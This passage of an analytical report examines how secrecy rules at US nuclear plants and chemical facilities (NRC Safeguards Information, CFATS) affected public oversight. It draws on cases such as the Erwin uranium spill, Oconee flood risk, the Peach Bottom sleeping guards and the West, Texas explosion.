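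The wider proposal is more controversial. It would replace many detailed security requirements with general performance goals. The NRC estimates that it would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would focus on credible risks "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that it would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the document that describes the attackers a plant must defeat is SGI. The public had a month to comment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

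Plant operators will take a larger part in planning and running the mock attacks from 2026 to 2028, after which the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the operator conducts itself. The operator may know its own weak points best, but it also has an interest in passing. The public sees only the totals, so the value of those totals depends heavily on who designs the test.

Opponents in licensing cases may also have less time. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported in October that the NRC had adopted a schedule meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC accepts a contention, without waiting for staff to finish their technical review. Licensing standards stay the same, but an opponent who needs SGI may have to fit a background check, and possibly a dispute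 over need to know, into a much shorter case.

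## When did nuclear secrecy hide failings from the public?

In two of the best-documented disputes over secrecy at American nuclear sites, the NRC had marked the documents "Official Use Only" rather than SGI. "Official Use Only" is a looser label that the NRC applied under its own policies. Labels had little to do with the other well-known failure of the period, in which guards slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The public learned of it because one of the guards made a video.

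### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors at a factory in Erwin, Tennessee. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into a glove box, an enclosure that workers reach into through fitted gloves, and spilled onto the floor. Enough of this solution in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. The NRC later judged that a chain reaction had been possible in both the glove box and a nearby elevator pit, and that it would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill. The spill kept the factory closed for seven months, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which summarises a New York Times story.

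The NRC did not tell the public or Congress about the spill for 13 months. It then mentioned it briefly in an April 2007 annual report, as one of only three incidents from 2006 serious enough to include. The Associated Press followed up and in May revealed the policy that had kept the spill secret, as CBS News recounts.

In March 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors raised a reasonable concern with the NRC that some documents on the NRC's website, when combined, could weaken security at the Erwin factory. In response, the NRC told its staff that August to mark all future correspondence with Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies about naval work as Official Use Only. It also removed 1,740 documents from its public archive and gave the papers about the policy the same marking.

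The NRC withheld everything in the category on the grounds that an attacker could combine harmless documents to learn something that none of them reveals alone. That might well be true, but the same argument could justify withholding any document. It also meant that the NRC did not have to consider what a particular document would reveal.

The policy also deprived people of a legal right. In February 2007 the NRC changed the factory's licence to require safety improvements, and anyone affected had 20 days to ask for a hearing. The order that explained this was marked Official Use Only, so the public could not read it, and nobody asked for a hearing.

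Leaders of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the NRC on 3 July 2007. In their letter, the Republicans agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information, but objected that it had also withheld many documents "of no security significance". The NRC (2007) published the order on 19 July and noted that the order did not identify any current security issues, so there was little reason to have hidden it.

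The NRC dropped its blanket secrecy policy on 31 August. By then the policy had covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents* reported that staff would need until at least May 2008 to review them all. In another release, the NRC described event reports that included two emergencies at BWX Technologies.

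The secrecy does not seem to have stopped the NRC from getting the factory repaired. In their letter, the Republicans accepted that the agency had worked with the company to resolve the safety problems. But the secrecy prevented neighbours from questioning whether the repairs were enough, and Congress from asking in time why the NRC had sought no fine. Representative Bart Stupak was still pressing that question in September 2007.

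### The dam above Oconee

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors downstream of the Jocassee Dam. In 2005 an NRC inspector found that Duke had made an opening in a flood wall to run a temporary cable and left it unsealed for nearly two years. The violation concerned poor work practices, but NRC staff also came to doubt whether the plant could survive a failure of the dam. Duke's analyses from the early 1990s had suggested that the wall would be inadequate, according to HuffPost.

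The NRC's internal draft *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard* said that the plant "does not appear to have adequate protection" against a flood from the dam, then gave reasons for letting it run until the end of 2010. An NRC engineer filed a formal dissent, disputing that Duke had assumed the worst case for the water level behind the dam. Both documents were marked "Official Use Only" and "security-related information", although they discuss an accident and the NRC usually publishes its analysis of accidents.

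Richard Perkins, another NRC engineer, wrote a broader study of dams upstream of nuclear plants. He finished it in 2011, four months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. He concluded that a dam failure could disable essential safety systems, and identified threats of varying significance at more than two dozen plants. The NRC published the study with large parts removed.

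In 2012 Perkins complained to the agency's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, that the missing passages quoted NRC records showing the agency had failed to act properly on what it knew. He wrote that the agency might be hiding the passages to avoid embarrassment. That September Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk engineer, sent the chairman a long letter with a similar warning about Oconee. In the subject line of his covering email, preserved in NRC's *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, he warned of a "Fukushima scenario".

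The NRC gave several reasons for the redactions. HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* lists commercial confidentiality, harm to private or government interests, and danger to someone's life or safety. Claims Journal's *Regulators Warn of Flood Risk at South Carolina Nuclear Plant* (2012) reported that the aim was to protect infrastructure that could become a target. In The Hill's *Nuclear engineer accuses regulators of safety cover-up*, an NRC spokesman said the agency could not discuss its reasons but had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security and two agencies responsible for dams. The advocacy group PEER, which sued for the records, said all three had agreed to the records' release.

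The security argument is stronger here than at Erwin. Publishing an official finding that a dam's collapse could disable a reactor might give someone a reason to attack the dam. But maps already show that the dam is upstream. People living near the plant would have wanted to know how long the NRC had known about the problem, and that information wouldn't help an attacker.

The NRC released some of the material about a year after Criscione wrote his letter, when it gave PEER a copy of the letter and other documents. In 2016, Criscione was still using FOIA to request studies of the dam's security that the Inspector General had reviewed, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

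The engineers may have been wrong about the danger. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, had the NRC investigate its own handling of flood risks at Oconee and 18 other plants. The NRC found the allegations unsubstantiated. Criscione and four experts he named disputed this, and he objected particularly to the NRC's decision to lower its estimate of how high Oconee's flood barrier needed to be. In *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the Office encouraged the NRC to consider their comments carefully but did not decide who was right. The complaint about secrecy holds either way, because even if the plant was safe, publishing the full analysis would have let independent engineers confirm it.

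### A vague label beside a defined one

An official can mark a document as SGI only if it meets a legal definition. At Erwin, staff decided whether to mark a letter Official Use Only based on who had written it and what programme it concerned. At Oconee, they could apply that label to a safety analysis because a dam is also a possible target. Both decisions would have been hard to justify under the definition of SGI.

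The vague label also left staff unsure whom they could talk to. In an October 2012 message that the NRC later released, Criscione argued that the guidance could make employees think they needed an undefined "need to know" before sharing such documents with Congress. The SGI statute, by contrast, protects the responsible congressional committees' access. This kind of confusion seems to have lasted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that some of the agency's secrecy agreements lacked legally required wording about whistleblowers' rights, and warned that this might discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing.

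Even a precise definition does not prevent every abuse. The NRC keeps a secret description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that NRC staff removed certain weapons from a draft of this description after the industry objected, partly over cost. The NRC attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO thought the process at least made it look as if staff had based the threat on what companies were willing to defend against. The commissioners then removed two more weapons without explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably face.

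The public learned of this only because GAO's auditors were allowed to read the protected material and then published a version without the sensitive details. Officials may also misuse SGI more often than the record suggests, since an employee who leaks it to expose a failing risks prison.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 a former security manager at Peach Bottom wrote to the NRC's inspectors at the plant. He had worked for Wackenhut, which supplied guards to the plant's owner, Exelon. He said that guards were exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts, napped for 10 minutes or more, woke one another to answer radio checks, and were afraid to report any of this. He suggested putting cameras in several places, including the room where guards waited between patrols, and asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

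According to a later review by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, regional officials decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, partly because they had not been able to confirm earlier complaints. They thought the letter lacked detail but did not call the writer, who later said he would have given them the names of guards who could back him up. They then asked Exelon to investigate. NRC guidance said not to refer complaints about a company's management to the company, and two of the letter's three concerns were about management.

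The NRC's summary for Exelon left out the suggestion about the waiting room and how the guards covered for one another. Exelon's two investigators never visited the waiting room. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that was sleeping, and found nothing. An NRC inspector doubted that some of Exelon's checks would catch anyone but still judged the response reasonable. The NRC had sent a security inspection team to the plant on the day it referred the complaint, but did not ask the team to look into it. The NRC closed the file on 22 August.

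On 10 September a reporter from the New York television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at the plant, but gave almost no other details. The regional office met the same day and judged this a potentially significant safety issue. Its inspectors soon began frequent unannounced visits, by day and night. The video, which a guard named Kerry Beal had recorded in the waiting room between March and August, showed ten inattentive guards.

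According to *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that took up the case, Beal had told a supervisor about the problem in February. Beal also accused Exelon and the NRC of retaliating against him after he went public.

Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract. It also agreed to pay a $65,000 fine, according to an ABC News report reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2010), but maintained that the guards' behaviour had never compromised security. The NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, told the Daily Record/Sunday News, "The NRC missed it and the plant missed it" (*Agency missed sleeping guards*, 2008). The agency introduced random checks of guard posts at every plant, including at weekends, as Klein (2007) told Senator Arlen Specter. The NRC (2008) also reviewed how it handles complaints.

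The NRC keeps complaints confidential to protect the people who make them, and at Peach Bottom they clearly wanted that protection. No secrecy marking caused the failure there, but confidentiality meant that nobody outside the agency and the company could see how little checking had been done. The regional director thought a more thorough inquiry would have ended the same way, because the guards denied everything when NRC investigators questioned them after the broadcast. He may be right about interviews, but the former manager had proposed using cameras, and camera footage eventually settled the matter.

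### Mock attacks and their public scores

The NRC began testing plants with mock attacks in 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman, who works at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, says that the industry pressed for an end to the tests and that the NRC cancelled them in the summer of 1998. The head of the testing programme, David Orrik, formally objected, but senior managers overruled him. The NRC restored the tests only after dissenting staff went to the press.

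GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) then examined the reports of all 80 tests up to September 2001. The NRC had given plants as much as 12 months' notice, and at least 45 of them used the time to add guards, barriers or training beyond their normal security. Of these, 10 (22 percent) lost to the attackers at least once, compared with 19 (54 percent) of the 35 that relied on their normal defences. Plants chose whether to prepare, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Plants could also remove the additions afterwards, so most of the tests measured defences that a real attacker might never have faced. In November 2000, the NRC banned plants from adding guards and barriers for the tests.

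GAO reported 29 failures in 80 tests, a lower rate than Lyman's, perhaps because later tests went better or because GAO and Lyman counted failures differently. Residents could not have checked either figure.

Some of the public ratings on the NRC's website were misleading. At one plant, an inspector found a guard who had been asleep for more than half an hour. At another, guards let several people in without searching them after detectors found metal in their clothing. The NRC treated both as minor violations that needed no written reply, and rated both plants as "meeting security objectives". In 2000 and 2001, it recorded 72 minor security violations like these and no serious ones. The NRC (2003) told Representative Edward Markey that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and overlooked major improvements since the September 11 attacks.

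The agency nevertheless changed the tests along the lines GAO had recommended, and in 2005 Congress wrote them into law.

| | Tests from 1991 to 2001 | Tests after the redesign of November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at each plant | About every 8 years | Every 3 years |
| Notice of the date | Up to 12 months | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Mock attackers | Off-duty guards and plant managers | A team with training in military tactics |
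| Weapons | Mostly rubber guns | Laser equipment that registers hits |

GAO watched three of the new inspections for its 2006 report. It considered one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". NRC inspectors stayed there until the owner had installed more equipment, and the owner reported spending another $37 million over the next six months. The plant passed a second inspection. GAO also saw lapses that could have given guards hints about the coming mock attack, and the NRC tightened its procedures in response.

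In 2026, NRC staff wrote in a background paper for the commissioners that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in a plant's written security plan. They listed three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking team, standard equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC. The attacking teams are only partly independent, since industry bodies manage them under NRC oversight. The NRC does not use these protections when it observes a plant's own exercise, which is the only kind of exercise it plans to keep after 2028. In July 2025, the industry's lobbying group had asked the NRC to stop running the mock attacks.

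The public may also no longer learn how many exercises were effective or ineffective. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reported that staff wanted to drop the terms used to grade exercises, so that plants would concentrate on correcting weaknesses. They also proposed cutting the time spent on these inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The commissioners approved the revisions in April, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The NRC argues that the revised programme helps its inspectors gauge a plant's performance better.

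### What has secrecy protected?

The NRC argues that published details would help attackers. That is hard to dispute for details of a patrol route or a plant's failed defence, and none of the critics here asked for those. But there is little public evidence that the protection has worked. The NRC report on security in 2025 lists two inspections of how fuel factories protected SGI, both without violations. Its table for power plants doesn't list this type of inspection, and the report gives no count of SGI leaks or of penalties for them. In the lapses that GAO saw during mock attacks, the information reached the defenders, so those lapses are little evidence of whether real attackers have obtained anything.

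No terrorist group has mounted an armed assault on an American nuclear power plant, but this is weak evidence for secrecy because such attacks would be rare anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack somewhere in the country is 2 percent a year without secrecy and 1 percent with it. The chance of 25 years without an attack is then

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60 percent without secrecy, and 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78 percent with it.

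Even if secrecy halved the risk of an attack, 25 years without one would be likely with or without secrecy. Guards, fences, intelligence work and attackers' preference for easier targets could also explain the absence of attacks.

A nuclear plant can go unattacked for years without being well defended. Lyman recounts, from the 9/11 Commission's report, that al-Qaeda's plotters considered attacking a plant near New York but rejected it partly because they wrongly believed that the airspace around it was protected. Their mistake is also one argument for keeping weaknesses secret.

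### Did secrecy make officials complacent?

The best evidence of complacency is how differently officials behaved once outsiders were watching. The NRC's regional office took five months to dismiss a detailed letter about Peach Bottom, but acted within a few hours on a vague phone call from a reporter. The agency restored its mock attacks after a leak. It kept the Erwin policy for almost three years, then abandoned it within months of the first press report.

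But confidential inspection did find faults. Publicity alone could not have exposed the weak plant that GAO visited, because somebody had to study its defences and stage an attack on them. Publishing the result before the repairs would have been reckless. NRC staff also identified the flood risk at Oconee themselves, and Nuclear Fuel Services made its safety improvements while the order requiring them was still secret.

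The confidential system therefore seems to have been better at finding problems than at making officials act on unwelcome ones. At Peach Bottom it failed even to confirm a problem that an insider had described accurately. Causes other than secrecy may also have contributed. The NRC inspector who reviewed Exelon's answer said the agency lacked the staff to verify what companies told it, and officials were tired of complaints they had never been able to confirm. An open system would have had those problems too, but a reporter or a rival expert could have challenged the weak investigation sooner.

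These cases probably make confidential oversight look worse than it is, because the public hears about it mainly when it fails. When a plant quietly fixes a serious weakness, the public sees at most one more finding in an annual total. Failures that nobody leaked are also missing from the record, and outsiders cannot tell whether they outnumber the quiet fixes.

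## How did the confidential regime for chemical site security work?

Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the public could not read even a summary of a chemical plant's security plan or find out whether the government had approved it. Congress created the programme in 2006 through one section of a Department of Homeland Security spending act. The Department issued the main rule in April 2007 and, that November, a list of 322 "chemicals of interest" with a threshold quantity for each, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013).

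An attacker could release some of these chemicals to poison or burn people nearby, or steal others to make a weapon. The programme therefore covered food factories, universities and fertiliser warehouses as well as chemical manufacturers. Congress exempted public water systems, nuclear sites and some port facilities, most of which already had other security rules.

### One facility's path through the programme

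Suppose a warehouse began to stock one of the listed chemicals above its threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, it went through these steps:

| Step | Usual deadline | What the facility supplied | What the Department decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen, an online survey | 60 days after acquiring the chemical | Its location, its chemicals and their quantities | Whether it was high risk, and a provisional tier from 1 (highest) to 4 |
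| Security vulnerability assessment | 90 days after written notice | Its critical assets, likely threats, weak points and existing defences | Its final tier |
| Site security plan | 120 days after written notice | Measures to address each weak point | Whether to authorise the plan provisionally |
| First inspection | None | Access to the site and its records | Whether to approve the plan |
| Compliance inspections | About every two years | Evidence that it was following the plan | Whether to order corrections |

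Most facilities left the process after the first step. About 40,000 had sent in information by January 2013, and the Department considered about 4,400 of them high risk. It had assigned final tiers to 3,495, with 117 in the highest tier and 1,932 in the lowest. About 90 percent of these facilities were in the programme because somebody might steal their chemicals.

The plan had to satisfy 18 performance standards, which covered areas such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. The owner chose how to meet them, and the Department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. A small warehouse therefore didn't have to copy an oil refinery's defences. But reviewers had to judge each plan individually, and at first they had no guidance on how to do that.

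### What counted as secret

The legal category for all this paperwork was Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), it covered:

- vulnerability assessments, site security plans and any industry security programme that a facility used in place of its own plan
- the Department's letters and other documents about reviewing and approving them
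- documents about inspections and audits
- records that the rule required a facility to keep
- information from the first screening, when the Department decided whether a facility was high risk
- the sensitive parts of orders and notices
- anything similar that the Secretary of Homeland Security decided to add

The rule separated sensitive parts from the rest only in orders and notices. It protected other documents whole, so a harmless page of a site security plan was as secret as the list of weak points. The nuclear rules at least take into account whether releasing information could do significant harm, whereas most CVI was protected solely because of the type of document it was in.

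To become an authorised user, a person had to take the Department's training and apply for a user number. The need to know was a separate requirement and generally came from a job, such as working on a facility's security, supervising people who did, or giving a facility legal or technical advice about the federal requirements. The Department could also require a background check or a confidentiality agreement. It could admit someone who fitted none of the usual categories, but the rule included no procedure for outsiders to request access. Readers had to lock the documents away and destroy them when they no longer needed them.

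### Secrecy in court

Every page of CVI carried a warning that courts and agencies must treat it as classified information. If the Department took a facility to court for breaking the rules, the Secretary alone decided who on the other side could see protected material, and could require them to pass a background check first.

The government could also ask the judge, without the other side present, for permission to black out passages, substitute a summary or admit the facts that the passages would tend to prove. The judge read the original in private and had to approve the request if the substitute was enough for the defendant to prepare a defence. If the judge refused, the government could appeal before the trial continued.

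These procedures gave some protection to an accused company but none to a plant's neighbours. CVI was unavailable in any lawsuit unrelated to enforcing the programme unless the Secretary chose to disclose it, so a family suing a plant over a chemical release could not have forced the plant to hand over its security plan. Opponents of a nuclear licence, by contrast, can apply to see Safeguards Information.

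### Five years without an approved plan

In the summer of 2011, Rand Beers, the under secretary responsible for CFATS, asked Penny Anderson, the new director of the office that ran the programme, to assess it. She and her deputy finished their memorandum in November. Officials never meant to publish it, but someone leaked it to Fox News in December.

Fox News' *Beset by strife at chemical security office, DHS internal report claims anti-terrorism* quotes much of the memo. The office had not yet done a compliance inspection or designed a procedure for one. It had hired many people who were not qualified for their jobs. It had bought hazardous-materials suits and rappelling ropes, although its staff were regulators, not emergency responders. The memo warned that leaders in the Department and the administration might believe that "the program is further along than it actually is".

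Testifying for GAO, Caldwell (2012) cautioned in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the memo represented the views of the senior officials who prepared it. But its main facts held up. The Department had devoted about $442 million to CFATS from 2007 to 2012. Facilities had submitted more than 4,000 security plans, and The Washington Times (2012) reported in February that the Department had not approved any. Two months earlier, a senior official had told Fox News that the number was 38. GAO later counted 18 approvals between July and December 2012, all of them conditional.

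The office had also put some facilities in the wrong tier. In 2011 it corrected its computer model and lowered the tier of about 250 facilities, about 100 of which then left the programme. Some had presumably spent money on security the programme did not require. According to The Washington Times, staff had not reported the errors to senior managers.

Congress was also late to learn of all this. Senator Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, said the Department had misled Congress about the programme's effectiveness (Hess, 2011, *DHS Misled Congress About Chem Facility Program, Top Republican Says*). At a 2012 House hearing, the chairman complained that members were learning of the problems more than five years after authorising the programme. But Congress had some warning before the leak, because Beers had already acknowledged major setbacks in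 hearings and letters.

### Clearing the backlog

In April 2013, GAO estimated how long the remaining plans would take. About 3,120 were waiting for review, and the office expected to approve 30 to 40 a month:

3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, or 6.5 years, and 3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months, or about 8.7 years.

GAO rounded this to between seven and nine years. The estimate left out about 900 facilities that did not yet have a final tier, as well as the time to set up compliance inspections.

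The office turned out to be much faster. By November 2013 it had approved 362 plans, about 8 percent of the regulated facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2014). In July 2015 GAO expected the rest of the backlog to take only nine to 12 months, according to HSToday. By then the office had done just 83 compliance inspections, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015). GAO found that nearly half of the inspected facilities were not fully following their approved plans, and that the Department had not penalised any of them. By May 2018 the office had done 3,553 inspections.

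The leak probably helped, because it brought in GAO and several congressional committees. But some of the improvement might have happened without the publicity. Beers had ordered the assessment before anyone outside knew of the problem, and it came with a plan for repairs. In July 2012 the office also switched from having specialists read each security plan in turn to having a team read it together.

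Faster approvals are also weak evidence of better security. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the Department was not measuring how much less vulnerable facilities became once inspectors had verified their new defences. The Department agreed to start doing so. After eleven years of the programme, even people with full access to the plans could not say how much it had reduced the risk overall.

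### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, twelve days after GAO published its backlog estimate, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, according to the *Status Change Summary* from the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Hospitals treated more than 260 people, and the blast damaged more than 150 buildings outside the plant.

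The company had told Texas officials that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate in 2012. That was far more than the CFATS threshold, so the company should have filed a Top-Screen, but it never did. The Department of Homeland Security therefore never assessed the plant, assigned it a tier or sent an inspector.

Filing might not have prevented the explosion. CFATS treated such fertiliser mainly as something a terrorist might steal, so a security plan would have dealt more with locks and fences than with fire. The CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) examined heating, ventilation and contamination of the fertiliser pile as contributing factors. Later in 2016, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had started the fire deliberately, but it did not say who. If so, better site security might have helped.

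The case is clearer evidence of a weakness in self-reporting. A regulator that waits for companies to come forward can check the filings it receives, but it will not notice a missing one unless it compares its files with another list. Texas had such a list, but the Department had not compared it with its own, and outsiders could not because they weren't allowed to see which facilities had filed. If the register of CFATS filers had been public, a reporter could have compared it with the Texas records and quickly found the gap.

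A public register could also lead thieves to the chemicals, a serious concern for ammonium nitrate, which terrorists have used in large bombs. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in most states the public cannot easily find out where companies keep dangerous amounts of it, "ostensibly for security reasons". But agencies can compare their lists without publishing them, which would have caught the omission at West. GAO found in 2014 that federal data still did not fully show where facilities stored ammonium nitrate.

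Facilities that did file often made mistakes. In 2015 GAO recalculated how far a toxic cloud might travel from a random sample of 475 facilities and compared the results with the distances they had reported to the Department. It estimated that 4,173 facilities, about 11 percent of all that had filed, had reported the wrong distance (95 percent confidence interval 2,798 to 5,822). The Department had been using the reported distances to decide which facilities were high risk without checking them. In October 2016 it began to model the danger area itself and to review most surveys by hand. By February 2018 it had rejected 1,956 surveys, mostly for common reporting errors.

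### Emergency planners without access

Fire crews need to know what a site contains, as the deaths of 12 responders at West showed. The CFATS statute required the Department to share the information they needed, and the Department built a secure website for state and local officials. According to a CISA fact sheet, the website had two levels of access. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department that took over CFATS in 2018.) Basic access showed the name and location of every facility in the official's area that had filed a Top-Screen. Officials cleared for CVI could see more, including a facility's tier.

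In 2018 GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, which bring together fire crews, hospitals, officials and companies. Their areas contained 373 high-risk facilities. Thirteen of the committees said they did not have access to the CFATS data on the website. GAO had mostly picked counties with many such facilities, so the result does not show what share of all committees lacked access. It is still worrying, because the information would have been especially useful in these places.

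The committees could get some of this information elsewhere, since another federal law requires facilities to report many hazardous chemicals to state and local officials. But GAO found that more than 200 of the 322 CFATS chemicals might fall outside those requirements.

These planners were legally eligible for access, but the Department had not made sure they got it. According to a summary of its reply on the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the Department said that it could not force responders to use the website or visit a plant. It promised to contact the committees responsible for the top quarter of high-risk facilities by March 2019. It also pointed out that CFATS already required facilities to keep in regular touch with local responders, which it considered the most effective way to inform them. That is probably true where the facility does it well, but it again makes fire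 crews depend on the company for information.

### The lapse of July 2023

CFATS always had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly extended it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate before its summer recess, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The law expired at the end of 27 July, after which CISA could not enforce the programme.

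Companies no longer had to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow the security plans the Department had approved. CISA cancelled its upcoming inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA encouraged facilities to keep their defences. The regulations were still in the federal code in August 2026, but no law authorised them.

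The industry wanted the programme back. In a letter to senators, *230926 H R 4470 CFATS Reauthorization Senate* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged them to pass the House bill. Companies particularly missed having staff vetted against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they cannot consult themselves. CISA had been vetting about 500,000 people when the law expired. Over the life of the programme, it had found 13 people on the list.

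GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that about 3,200 facilities had been in the high-risk group in 2023 and that each now decided for itself how much security it needed. CISA had not formally assessed the effects of this change. Its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and it had stopped most of the site assessments it offered under the voluntary programme. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks, but the Department refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems.

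Supporters have tried to revive CFATS, including through an amendment to a defence bill, as the trade publication 3E reported. Congress had apparently not renewed it by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### What happened to the stored filings

The law has expired, but CISA's page *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* still tells people who hold CVI to safeguard it. It is unclear how far CISA could punish someone who didn't, since the penalties are part of the regulations that the agency says it cannot enforce.

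CISA's own copies were in the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system where facilities had filed everything from Top-Screens to security plans. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, six months after the lapse, hackers broke into an Ivanti remote-access device connected to it. Reporters revealed the intrusion in March, and CISA notified companies in June. CISA said that the filings were encrypted and that it had found no evidence that the hackers took any data. But it warned that the hackers might have accessed surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and the personal details of people it had vetted. It had no addresses for many of those people, so it asked their employers to pass on the warning.

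The regime had required companies to keep their CVI in safes and then collected thousands of their filings in one government system. A central collection is convenient for a regulator but more valuable to an attacker than any single plan. CISA's account suggests that the encryption worked, but the incident still weakens the assumption that information is safe once only the government and authorised readers have it. The Department's rule was to destroy CVI it no longer needed, subject to federal records laws, and it had less need for CVI after the programme expired.

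The filings had also become less useful for oversight. When GAO asked for the programme's inspection and enforcement data for its 2026 report, it learned that CISA no longer kept them in a form auditors could readily review, and it judged them too unreliable to use. Anyone can still read the public section of an old living will, but there is no similar record of what CFATS found or fixed.

### Did secrecy make companies candid?

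The industry argues that companies will admit their weaknesses only in private. The International Liquid Terminals Association, whose members store fuels and chemicals, made a version of this argument during an earlier campaign for renewal. Its *Senate Passes Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization* quotes the association's president as saying that CFATS works because "site operators and CISA collaborate and communicate". In 2026, representatives of trade associations and six companies told GAO that close relationships with CISA staff had let them discuss possible vulnerabilities candidly, without fear of sanctions.

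These companies had an interest in a friendly regulator, and GAO warned that their views might not be typical. They also said their trust in CISA declined when the staff they knew left, even though the agency was still protecting CVI. Personal relationships and the low risk of punishment seem to have mattered at least as much as confidentiality.

Confidentiality may have made people franker in conversation, but it did not make their written filings reliable. In 2013 officials told GAO that owners tended to overstate or understate their vulnerabilities. The office distrusted the answers so much that it ignored them when assigning tiers and treated every facility as equally vulnerable.

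The programme seems to have changed some facilities without public pressure. In December 2011 Beers said that about 1,300 facilities had removed all their listed chemicals since the programme began, and that another 600 had cut their stocks enough to no longer be regulated. The Department had not yet approved any plans. Some facilities may just have wanted to avoid the paperwork, or may have moved the chemicals elsewhere, and outsiders could not check.

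Outsiders learned late that the programme had stalled for years. Critics blame secrecy, but the confidentiality of the plans does not fully explain the delay. Publishing the number of plans that an office has received, approved and inspected does not expose any facility's defences, and GAO and the Congressional Research Service later published such figures without apparent harm. The Department could have released them every few months from 2007. Long before the memo leaked, Congress would have seen that no plans had been approved, though residents still would not have known whether their local plant was secure.

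## How much are people near chemical plants told about worst-case accidents?

A chemical plant that had to keep its CFATS security plan secret may also have had to file a mostly public accident plan. The Environmental Protection Agency requires accident plans under its Risk Management Program, which covers accidents such as burst tanks and failed valves but not deliberate attacks. Congress ordered the programme in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By early 2000 about 15,000 facilities had sent in plans.

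The EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency relied partly on public access to the plans instead of ordering specific new safety measures. Many plants already followed other accident-prevention rules, so their only significant new duties may have been to work out how far an accident could reach and to let the public see the result. Congress therefore weakened part of the regulation when it restricted access in 1999.

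### What a plan contains

A plan has an executive summary in ordinary prose, but most of the rest is numbers and ticked boxes. It covers serious accidents from the previous five years, how the plant tries to prevent accidents, and how it would respond to one. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a process gets the lightest rules if it has had no recent accident with effects offsite and a worst-case accident would not reach any homes or public places such as schools.

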